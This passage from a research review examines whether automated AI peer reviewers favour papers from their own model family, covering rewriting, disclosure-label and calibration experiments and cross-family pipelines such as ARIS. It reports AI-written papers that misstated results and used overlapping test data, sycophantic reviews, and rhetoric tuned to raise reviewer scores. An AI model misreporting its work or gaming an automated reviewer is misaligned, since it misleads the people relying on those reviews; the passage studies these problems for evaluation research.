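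### What the labels leave out

The study can't measure family preference, because the detector doesn't identify which model wrote a text. An assisted paper and its assisted review might both come from GPT-4o, or one might come from Claude and the other from Gemini. The interaction combines same-family and different-family pairs, so it also includes any general preference for machine-written text.

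The data probably include many same-family pairings, because the detector's machine vocabulary comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o output, and Sharma and colleagues note that GPT-4o dominated the market at the time. The test in which GPT-4o reviewed the papers therefore comes closest to showing how a model reviews its own family's writing. GPT-4o did not score accepted assisted papers more generously. But no reviewer from another family scored the same papers, so some other difference in how GPT-4o evaluates assisted and unassisted papers could hide a small family bonus.

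A real family preference could easily be too diluted to detect in reviews by people. Suppose a model adds 0.3 points to papers from its own family, roughly what the medical scores imply for a judge's own answers. If the reviewer's model shares a family with the paper's model half the time, and the reviewer passes on half of the model's bias, the interaction rises by only 0.075. The same-paper comparison at ICLR could barely detect an effect of 0.1.

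Most assisted papers are also quite different from the output of a research agent. A person usually chose the problem and ran the experiments, and a model may have written only a sixth of the text. An agent's paper contains far more machine prose, along with ideas and experimental choices that a model from the same family might approve of. An automated reviewer in a research pipeline also sets the score with no person to correct it. The conference data therefore show that assisted reviewers don't strongly favour assisted papers, but they set no useful upper limit on the same-family lift when one model family produces and reviews the papers unsupervised.

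## The same paper with different wording or a different stated author

Conference papers differ in quality, and detectors don't reveal which model helped to write them. An experimenter can avoid both problems by taking one paper and changing only its wording or only its stated author. The research stays the same, so its quality can't explain a change in score.

### Two rewriters and five reviewers

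Automated reviewers respond to wording. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 papers, the reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriters from more than one model family, which is necessary to test whether reviewers give higher scores to rewrites from their own family.

Researchers took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly over six bands of human scores, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each one. The rewrites had to keep the methods, reported values and findings. Most changed one of six aspects of presentation, such as how boldly the paper states its novelty or how complex its sentences are. A "joint" rewrite changed all six at once, in the direction the researchers labelled positive. Five automated reviewers scored the originals and the rewrites without being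 told which was which.

This table gives the mean change in score after a joint rewrite, compared with the authors' original.

| Reviewer | GPT-5.5's rewrite | Opus 4.8's rewrite | Extra for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.058 | +0.233 | 0.175 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.075 | +0.458 | 0.383 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.117 | +0.467 | 0.350 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.008 | +0.092 | 0.100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.136 | +0.193 | 0.329 |

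All five reviewers, including both GPT reviewers, scored Opus's versions higher than GPT-5.5's, so Opus was the more effective rewriter. If reviewers preferred their own family, the last column would show Sonnet 5 favouring Opus's versions by more than the unrelated reviewers do, and the GPT reviewers favouring them by less.

The figures fit that pattern weakly. Sonnet 5 gave Opus an extra 0.33 points, Gemini and Qwen gave an average of 0.28, and the two GPT models gave 0.23. The same-family lift is half the gap between the Sonnet 5 and GPT figures, or about 0.05 points.

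The lift disappeared when the reviewers used a stricter prompt, with instructions to give concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation for its own sake. Sonnet 5 then gave Opus an extra 0.30 and the GPT models gave it an extra 0.40, a lift of −0.05. The two unrelated reviewers, Gemini and Qwen, differed by 0.21 under the standard prompt and 0.41 under the strict one, in both cases more than the Claude reviewer differed from the GPT ones.

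The experiment could miss a small real lift, such as 0.1 points, because the margins of error on individual mean changes range from about 0.12 to 0.26 points.

The rewrites that changed one aspect at a time show that a reviewer can mark down its own family's prose. Compared with the original papers, Sonnet 5 scored these rewrites 0.22 points lower on average, while GPT-5.5 scored them 0.07 higher. Sonnet 5 lowered scores by about 0.28 for GPT-5.5's rewrites and about 0.17 for those by Opus, which is also a Claude model. GPT-5.5 raised scores by 0.05 for its own rewrites and 0.08 for Opus's.

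### Rewriting in a loop

A family bonus would do more damage in a research pipeline if it grew with each revision as the text became more like the reviewer's own prose. Li and colleagues tested for such growth by repeating the joint rewrite twice, each time starting from the previous version.

GPT-5.5 scored its own rewrites slightly below the originals, by 0.008 points after one round, 0.042 after two and 0.058 after three. Sonnet 5 scored Opus's rewrites above the originals, but the gap didn't grow over the three rounds (0.193, 0.127 and 0.151). The largest rise came from a reviewer in a different family, GPT-5 mini, which scored Opus's rewrites 0.467 points above the originals after one round and 0.941 above after three.

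In another test, each rewriter reviewed its own joint rewrite and revised the paper in response. GPT-5.5 scored the result 0.067 points below the original when GPT-5.5 had done the rewriting and review, and 0.375 points above it when Opus had. Averaged over all five reviewers, the self-review did not improve scores, and a second rewrite without feedback scored slightly higher.

ScientistTwo's in-loop reviewer did keep raising its scores, but ScientistTwo could run new experiments in response to the reviews, while these rewriters could change only the presentation. Its scores therefore probably didn't rise because its prose became more like the reviewer's.

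### What the rewrites changed

How a paper presented its evidence affected its score most. Averaged over rewriters, reviewers and prompts, versions that emphasised the reported comparisons scored 0.59 points higher than versions that played them down. The gap was 0.54 between bold and cautious claims of novelty, and only 0.01 between complex and simple language. The stricter prompt lowered the scores of rewritten papers by 1.36 points on average but did not make the reviewers less sensitive to presentation.

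The change in a paper's score after a joint rewrite also varied with its original score. Papers that a reviewer had originally scored between 1 and 3 gained 1.42 points on average, while those scored between 8 and 10 lost 0.88. Li and colleagues note that this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average on a second reading.

The rewrites may not have kept the research exactly the same, because the rewriters could alter captions, tables and the discussion of results, while the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels, equations and code. The study also used only automated reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have found some of the rewrites clearer and rated them higher for good reason.

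### Confident and cautious wording

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested two features of style on a larger sample of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each paper. Two varied how confidently the claims were worded, and two imitated habits that linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English, without adding grammatical errors.

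Six reviewers then scored every version. All six preferred the confident wording:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Gap between mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 0.8 |

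The remaining papers were ties. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers in their confident version but not their cautious one, and the reverse was true for 2.8%.

Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference, choosing the confident version seven times as often as the cautious one. A bias towards Claude's prose would not explain this, because Opus 5 wrote both versions. The ratio also depends on how noisy the reviewer is. When the models reviewed the same papers repeatedly, Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points and Sonnet's had one of 0.49. Random variation pushes a reviewer's preferences towards an even split, which helps to explain why Gemini's ratio was only 1.3. The gap between mean scores is a fairer comparison, and on that measure Sonnet 4.6 came third.

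Comparing Opus 5's versions with the original papers is a better test of family preference. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, but Sonnet 4.6 did not. This is evidence against a strong family preference, though Opus 5 left about 80% of the sentences in the confident versions unchanged, so the reviewers saw little new Claude prose.

All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging words per thousand, such as "may" and "suggests", compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Much of the gap between confident and cautious wording is therefore probably a penalty for unusually heavy hedging. This penalty isn't obviously a bias, because hedging signals that the authors are less sure of a claim.

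The native and non-native versions received almost identical scores. To check that the experiment could detect a preference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told reviewers to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then chose the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, compared with 1.3 times under the normal prompt.

Reviewers from all six developers or model lines preferred confident wording, so changing the reviewer's family wouldn't remove this preference. It could contribute to a general preference for machine-written text if research agents hedge less than human authors do.

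### Telling the reviewer that an AI wrote the paper

From 2027, every ICLR submission must include a section on how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) replaced that section in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and left the rest of each paper unchanged. The new statements ranged from no AI use to attributing the whole paper to AI. Intermediate statements described AI help with writing or code, or an AI agent that ran the experiments under the authors' review.

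Six automated reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google that gave a rating either directly or after writing a review. The sixth was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text.

Statements that AI helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to ratings, compared with a statement of no AI use. Every reviewer scored papers lower when the statement attributed all the work to AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings fell by 0.37 points when it rated directly and by 0.27 after a written review. Gemini 4 Argon's fell by 0.52 and 0.43 respectively, and Jev's most likely rating fell by 2.42. The table gives the results for the other three language models, including when the statement named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the AI that did all the work.

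| Reviewer and setting | Entirely by AI | Unnamed agent | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, rating only | −0.45 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, after review | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating only | −4.12 | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, after review | −0.51 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
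| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rating only | −0.42 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after review | −0.47 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

Haiku, the Claude reviewer, slightly favored its own name, scoring papers by an agent named Claude 0.10 points higher than papers by one named Gemini, both when it rated directly and when it rated after a review. The Gemini reviewers, Flash and Pro, showed no consistent preference. Flash scored papers under the Gemini name 0.07 points higher than papers under the Claude name when it rated directly, but 0.02 lower after a review. Pro scored papers under the Gemini name lower in both settings, by 0.07 and 0.06 points.

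Averaging the two Gemini reviewers and applying the usual formula gives a same-family lift of 0.05 for direct ratings and 0.03 for ratings given after a review. Lifts this small could easily be due to chance. Leysen and colleagues compared each statement with the one declaring no AI use, not the names with each other, and some changes as large as 0.14 were not significant.

The name ChatGPT received the largest penalty in five of the six rows. Jev's probability-weighted average rating also fell most for ChatGPT, by 0.73 points, compared with 0.32 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. This looks more like a reaction to ChatGPT's reputation than a preference for a rival family. No OpenAI model was among the reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a GPT reviewer would penalise the name less. Sonnet and Argon, two of the three reviewers that significantly penalised an unnamed agent, were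 not given the versions with names.

Flash deducted 4.12 points from a paper described as entirely by AI, but only 0.51 when it wrote a review first, so the review setting can matter far more than the stated author. Part of the penalty may also have come from the wording, because that description was the only one disclosing AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility for the content.

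Small penalties can still change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a venue where one automated reviewer accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and a single accepted paper then discloses that an unnamed agent did the experiments. Sonnet, rating directly, would reject 18 percentage points more of these papers than it would after a repeat review alone, and the difference for Argon was 16 points.

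The disclosure penalty lowers scores, while the preference for machine-written text raised them in the simulated conference, where reviewers saw no disclosure statement. An agent's paper could therefore score higher for its prose and lower for disclosing how it was made, and a score that combines the two effects would understate both.

### Telling the judge that the text is its own

A label can also tell a judge that it is reading its own work, so the judge doesn't need to recognize it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests the effect of such labels. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 single sentences, such as descriptions of characters or settings. The researchers paired each judge's own sets with sets by other models that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judges then scored every set again, once with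 the label "your own selection" and once with the label "another language model".

On a scale from 1 to 7, judges scored sets labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, whoever had chosen them. The true source made a difference of only 0.02. Averaged over the ten judges, the "other model" label had the larger effect, lowering scores by 0.28 relative to the unlabelled scores, while the "own" label raised them by 0.15.

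The effect of the stated author varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own and left the others nearly unchanged. GPT-5.5 instead lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's.

The design doesn't show why the second label lowers scores. No label named a human author, so the judges may have been reacting to another model's authorship or to machine authorship in general. The disclosure experiment shows that machine authorship alone can lower a paper's score.

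The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals, a task closer to automated review. Each of the ten models wrote nine proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote them all in a common style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. It lowered feasibility by 0.116, so the label doesn't just make a judge more generous.

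The true author again made no significant difference to the score, but this doesn't show that judges are impartial towards their own ideas, because the researchers matched proposals on the judge's unlabelled scores. If a judge had inflated the scores of its own proposals, the matching would have paired them with better proposals by other models and hidden the bias.

In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, naming the author of every answer slightly reduced self-preference instead of increasing it, possibly because of the kind of label used. The label "your own" tells the judge that it wrote the answer, whereas a model may not recognize a product name as its own, and the name also carries a reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. This made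 Claude look biased towards itself and Gemini look biased against itself.

### Wording, stated author and ideas

The rewriting experiments isolate the effect of wording, to the extent that the rewriters followed their instructions. The disclosure and label experiments isolate the effect of what a reviewer is told about authorship, because the text under review stays the same in every comparison. None of these experiments tests whether a reviewer favours its own family's choice of problem, method or experiment. The papers that the models rewrote reported research done by people, and the matching hid any such preference in the proposals.

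A developer can remove the effect of a stated author by not telling the reviewer who wrote the paper, as Leysen and colleagues suggest conferences do. This would also stop a pipeline from telling a model that it is reviewing its own draft. The effect of wording is harder to remove, because the reviewer has to read the paper.

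## Reviewers calibrated on human decisions: The AI Scientist and Agents4Science

A developer who can't keep bias out of a reviewer can still check its scores against human scores. The AI Scientist and Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers, both checked their automated reviewers against real conference decisions before using them on papers by AI systems. Checking a reviewer on human papers can show whether it is too lenient, but not whether it favours papers by its own model family, because no model wrote them.

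### The reviewer in The AI Scientist

Yamada and colleagues built their Automated Reviewer on o4-mini, an OpenAI model. It reads the text of a paper and fills in a form based on the NeurIPS guidelines, with an overall score from 1 to 10 and a decision to accept or reject. The model reviews each paper five times and then, acting as area chair, merges the five reviews into one.

The researchers tested the automated reviewer on ICLR papers, whose decisions are public. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions may have been in the model's training data, and a second set from 2025, after the model's *knowledge cutoff* (the date when its training data ends).

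Yamada and colleagues took their human benchmark from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, whose organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and measured how well the other committee matched them. Their measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing gives 50%.

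| | Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The drop after the cutoff is within the margins of error, so the reviewer probably didn't rely much on remembered decisions. The human committee and the Automated Reviewer both scored 66%, but the committee rejected half of the good papers, while the reviewer accepted half of the bad ones. Accepting bad papers is the more harmful mistake for a research agent that uses the review as a filter.

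Yamada and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer had a higher F1 score than the human committee, 0.62 to 0.49 on the older papers and 0.67 to 0.49 on the newer ones. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that were right with the share of acceptable papers that it found. It rises when more of the papers are acceptable, and 27% were in the NeurIPS data, compared with 35% in the older ICLR set and 44% in the newer one. At the NeurIPS share, the error rates in the table would give the Automated Reviewer an F1 of 0.54 or 0.51, so most of its lead comes from the higher share of acceptable papers in the ICLR sets.

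The reviewer's leniency depended heavily on its prompt and its model. In the tests that Yamada and colleagues used to choose a setup, o4-mini accepted 45% of the rejected papers. That rose to 88% with an added instruction to accept when uncertain and fell to 18% with an instruction to reject when uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the rejected papers and GPT-4o accepted 3%, so a threshold that suits one model can be useless for another.

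The validation was also somewhat easier than reviewing new submissions because the accepted papers were final versions, which the authors had improved in response to reviews, while the rejected ones were the original submissions.

### Papers by different writers

Yamada and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had produced with core models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scores rose with the core model's release date, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). They conclude that better models produce better papers. That is the most likely explanation, although a reviewer model from 2025 might also find the prose of other recent models more predictable.

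Five of the eleven models in their list come from OpenAI, the reviewer's family: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The researchers fitted one trend line to all the models and did not test whether OpenAI's models lie above it. Each point averages only three or six papers, so a small scoring bonus for them would be hard to detect.

The core model may not be the one that writes the paper. In the newer version of The AI Scientist, a Claude model writes the code by default, while OpenAI models handle the planning, analysis and writing. If the researchers swapped only the coding model, a paper listed under Claude could be written mostly by OpenAI models.

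A simpler version of the system, which starts from code that people wrote, gives a clearer comparison. Each of four models proposed about 50 ideas on each of three topics: diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise), small language models, and grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The table shows the Automated Reviewer's average scores.

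| Writer | Diffusion | Language models | Grokking | Papers finished, out of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 3.40 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 43 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 2.61 | 2.63 | 2.81 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 66 |

GPT-4o is the only writing model from the reviewer's family. Its papers averaged 2.70 over all three topics, the same as DeepSeek's and 0.39 below Claude's.

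This doesn't rule out a family bonus, because a single reviewer's scores can't separate a bonus from quality. For example, GPT-4o's papers might deserve 2.4 and receive an extra 0.3. The only other evidence is the researchers' own reading of the papers, in which they ranked Claude's best and GPT-4o's second. If the reviewer gave GPT-4o's papers a large bonus, it should have ranked them at least second, but it placed them below DeepSeek's on two of the three topics. This is weak evidence against a large bonus, since the researchers gave no scores of their own and don't describe a blind comparison.

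### What the workshop reviewers noticed and missed

Human reviewers also judged three of The AI Scientist's papers. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report submitting the papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

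The researchers chose the successful paper's idea from a pool of 25, then picked one of eight experimental runs and one of 24 write-ups. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

The Automated Reviewer by default belongs to the same model family as the models that write the papers. With its usual prompt, it rated all three papers below the standard of a leading conference, and the researchers reached the same judgment in their own review. After they adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standard, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had accepted. That is encouraging, but loosening the prompt will eventually cause some paper to pass, and picking one of the three at random would match the human decision a third of the time.

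The accepted paper used simple arithmetic expressions to test a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalised large changes in the network's internal state from one symbol to the next, but it didn't help. The workshop reviewers liked the idea and the clear account of its failure. They asked for a better explanation of why the method should have worked, and for tests on other kinds of network and more realistic tasks.

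They missed two more serious problems that the researchers found by reading the code. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, although the paper described them as unseen. The code also penalised changes in the network's input representations, whereas the paper described a penalty on its *hidden states*, the running memory it builds up as it reads. In the two published reviews, neither reviewer raised either problem, and one repeated the paper's wrong description in the summary.

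An automated reviewer that perfectly matched these human reviewers would also have accepted the paper. Calibrating on human scores can therefore correct an automated reviewer's leniency without making it better at catching errors that nobody can find without the code.

### Why accuracy on human papers may not carry over

A simple formula shows what tuning on human papers can and can't fix:

score = a + c × quality + g × (machine-written) + f × (same family) + noise

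Here a is the reviewer's leniency, c is its sensitivity to quality, g is its general preference for machine-written text and f is its family bonus. As in the ICLR regression, each bracket is 1 or 0. Both are 0 for human papers, so g and f drop out and a developer can estimate only a and c from those papers. A reviewer could match human scores perfectly on human papers and still pass weak papers written by its own model family.

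Machine-written papers can also fail in ways that human papers seldom do. Careful presentation is some evidence of careful work in a human paper, but an agent can write polished text about experiments that went wrong or never happened. One of the rejected workshop papers reported small improvements from a standard correction but contained no results for it. It also gave a test accuracy of 85% where its own figure showed 75%. Another paper by The AI Scientist described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower is better on that measure. The Automated Reviewer raised valid concerns about that paper but only partly identified its main weaknesses.

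The quality range differs as well. Yamada and colleagues tested whether the Automated Reviewer could tell accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones. Most of the machine papers in the table above scored below 4, far from that boundary, so the test gives little evidence about whether a difference between 2.7 and 3.1 is meaningful.

### Three reviewers at Agents4Science

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. A human expert, who couldn't see the automated reviews, then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

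Before the conference, the organisers ran the reviewers on human papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025 and refined the instructions to maximise the correlation between automated and human scores. All three reviewers used the same final instructions.

| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
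| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The tuning left a gap of 1.93 points between the strictest and the most lenient reviewer. A correlation doesn't change if a reviewer adds two points to every score, so tuning for correlation can make a reviewer rank papers as people do, but it doesn't correct leniency.

The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini is far larger than any same-family bonus in the earlier experiments. The medical judges favored their own answers by about 0.17 on a scale of the same width, less than a tenth of that gap. If each paper had gone to one randomly chosen reviewer, the choice of reviewer would have mattered much more than whether the reviewer and author shared a model family. Since all three reviewers scored every paper, their leniency affected all submissions equally.

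### Distance from the human scores

The distances in the last column of the table cover only papers that the automated reviewers had already rated highly, so regression to the mean will tend to make the human scores lower.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the inflation. Gemini can't score a paper above 6. If it scored nearly all of these papers higher than the human expert did, as its leniency suggests, the experts' average was at most about 6 − 2.73 = 3.3. The three automated reviewers had averaged at least 4 on every paper, so together they would be at least 0.7 points more generous than the experts, even though GPT-5 was strict overall.

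GPT-5's small distance is also less impressive than it looks. Its average score over all submissions was 2.30, and it must have scored most of the papers that reached the human experts higher than that. No human reviewed the other 174 papers, so GPT-5 may have been much too harsh on typical submissions.

Bianchi and colleagues describe some of Gemini's praise as sycophantic. One of its reviews called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper's authors had reported only their positive results. Bianchi and colleagues don't say which model wrote the paper, so the example can't show whether Gemini favors its own model family or is generous to all papers.

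### Missing scores by writing model

Bianchi and colleagues did not break down the review scores by writing model. They report only that OpenAI's GPT models contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude models to 33.3% each, with some papers using several models. Without the same shares for all submissions, we can't tell whether papers written with any one family were more likely to be accepted.

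The conference made its papers, reviews and disclosure forms public, so other researchers could calculate the lift. For each paper by a single model family, they would subtract each reviewer's average score from the score it gave the paper, then compare the result for the reviewer from the paper's own family with the results for the other two. About 73% of the accepted papers named a single model, which would suggest roughly 180 usable submissions. Assuming a standard deviation of about one point and the average correlation of 0.48 between reviewers, the margin of error would be about ±0.13, just small enough to detect a bonus as large as the one in the medical study.

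Human scores would be much less precise for this purpose. GPT-5's average distance of 0.91 implies that the difference between its score and an expert's has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Comparing 40 papers from the reviewer's family with 39 others would give a margin of about ±0.5. Reducing that margin to ±0.17 would take about 700 papers with human reviews. Researchers would still need human scores to measure a general preference for machine-written text.

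### The same reviewers on newer papers

An automated reviewer may lose its calibration when its underlying model is updated. Baumann and colleagues ran the Agents4Science reviewer with newer GPT and Claude models on 60 human submissions to ICLR 2026. On a ten-point scale, the GPT reviewer's scores averaged 7.3 and the Claude reviewer's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. GPT-5 had been the strictest reviewer at Agents4Science, but the newer GPT model gave higher scores than Claude. The papers and the scale also differed, so the model update isn't the only possible explanation.

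The automated scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human scores but at 0.49 with each other. With 60 papers, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, but the gap between the two figures is still striking. The automated reviewers share something that human reviewers don't, which could be insight or bias. Their reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human reviews were, and they reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in the Claude reviewer's comments on 21.7% of the papers. Agreement between automated reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, which limits how much a panel of them can correct.

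Baumann and colleagues also suggest that their rewriting experiment shows self-preference, because the rewrites raised scores from GPT reviewers more than scores from Claude. However, GPT models did all the rewriting, so the GPT reviewers might respond more to any rewriting. Testing this would require a second family of rewriters. In the experiment that included one, GPT reviewers scored Claude's rewrites higher than GPT's.

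### How reliable are the human scores?

In the ICLR 2026 data from Baumann and colleagues, human scores separated accepted from rejected papers better than machine scores did. They ranked 82% of pairs of accepted and rejected papers correctly, against 71% for machine scores (AUCs of 0.822 and 0.710). The comparison favours human scores, though, because the area chairs who made the decisions had read the reviews, so the figures partly measure whose reviews the chairs trusted. The human average probably also covers more reviews per paper, since only 21% of all reviews were machine-written, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. The result shows that human scores contain information that machine scores lack, but not how well either measures a paper's quality.

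The NeurIPS 2021 experiment shows how noisy human decisions are. Its two committees judged the same 764 papers and agreed on 561, or 73%. Since both rejected about three-quarters of the papers, they would have agreed on 61% by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31. The second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the first accepted.

This noise limits how accurate any reviewer can appear. If each committee's judgment is the paper's true quality plus random error, both normally distributed, the counts imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the two committees' underlying judgments. Under this model, a reviewer that knew every paper's true quality would match a single committee's decisions with a balanced accuracy of only about 75%. If ICLR's decisions are equally noisy, the Automated Reviewer's 66% is closer to the best possible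 result than it seems.

Random disagreement among human reviewers makes their scores less precise but does not bias them, because the errors average out over many papers. Preferences that reviewers share remain in the average, so if experts undervalue negative results or unfamiliar methods, an automated reviewer tuned to their scores will learn to do the same. Humans would also have to score papers by several model families before their scores could be used to measure the bonus an automated reviewer gives its own family.

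### Expert reviews against Claude's

Automated reviewers may now write better reviews than people do, which raises the question of whether human judgment is still the right standard. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review university researchers' drafts before journal submission. The 134 human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their reviews high or very high.

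Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the automated reviews under two conditions. In one, it received the same guidelines as the human reviewers and had no tools. In the other, it had a prompt designed for it and could search the web. GPT-5.5 judged which review was better, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The automated reviews were judged better than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no fabricated sources and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

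Choosing a judge from another model family guards against family preference, but not against a general preference for machine-written text. King and Worthington tested for this general preference by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, so the result doesn't depend only on GPT-5.5's preferences. The editors' verdicts are the most direct evidence because they don't depend on a model's preferences at all.

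Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated the automated reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Baumann and colleagues describe a survey at the AAAI 2026 conference, where participants preferred the automated reviews on six of nine criteria but found them more likely to contain technical errors. Differences between the models and between the human reviewers probably explain some of the disagreement.

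Even a clear win for automated reviews doesn't show that their scores can replace human ones. The rapidPeer guidelines asked reviewers to help authors improve their drafts, not to judge whether a paper met a journal's standard. A model can give excellent advice and still score every paper too high, or favor papers written by its own model family. People submitted all of the manuscripts, so the study can't show whether Claude would review a paper by another Claude model as fairly.

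## Research pipelines that use a reviewer from another model family

A developer who can't measure a reviewer's family bonus can try to avoid it by using a *cross-family reviewer*, an automated reviewer from a different model family than the writer. This removes any extra credit that a model gives to its own family's text. Developers also hope that a model with different training will notice mistakes that the writer's family tends to overlook, which would be useful even if family preference were negligible.

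Many pipelines still use a reviewer from the same model family as the research agent. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), for example, the in-loop reviewer comes from the same family as the model managing the research. The experiment had five runs and no version without the reviewer, so it is unknown whether that choice affected the results.

### ARIS

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, May 2026) describes an open-source system that makes cross-family review the default. A Claude model does the research and writing, and GPT-5.4 reviews the work. Users can reverse the roles or connect a reviewer from another developer, such as Google's Gemini. The system recommends using different families but allows a same-family pair.

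A review round starts when the writing agent has produced work to check, such as code, an experiment plan or a draft. The agent sends the reviewer file paths and a goal for the review, but no summary, and the reviewer opens the files itself. Yang, Li and Li chose this design because a reviewer that reads a summary judges the writer's account of the work, and any mistake in that account carries over into the review.

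The reviewer then scores the work against a rubric and returns a list of problems to fix. The writing agent works through the list, running new experiments if it needs more evidence. It must try at least two different remedies before marking a problem as unresolved. The loop ends when the score exceeds 6 out of 10 and the agent has resolved every critical item, or after four rounds.

The user can give the reviewer only the manuscript, the manuscript and result files, or the whole code repository. By default, the reviewer has *fresh* context: each round starts a new conversation, so its earlier opinion can't influence the next one. The user can instead choose *cross-round* context, in which the reviewer keeps its earlier comments and checks whether the agent addressed them.

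A separate audit looks for unsupported claims. One reviewer inspects the evaluation code for faults such as "correct" answers that a model made up. The system then marks each claim as supported, partly supported or invalidated. Finally, a reviewer with no earlier context compares the numbers in the manuscript with the raw results. Workshop reviewers missed errors of this kind in The AI Scientist's accepted paper because they didn't read the code. A failed check doesn't stop the pipeline, though.

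The only evidence that this works is one overnight run of about eight hours and four rounds. The system ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, while the reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. The same reviewer guided the revisions and gave the score. In ScientistTwo, scores produced this way rose much more than an outside reviewer's.

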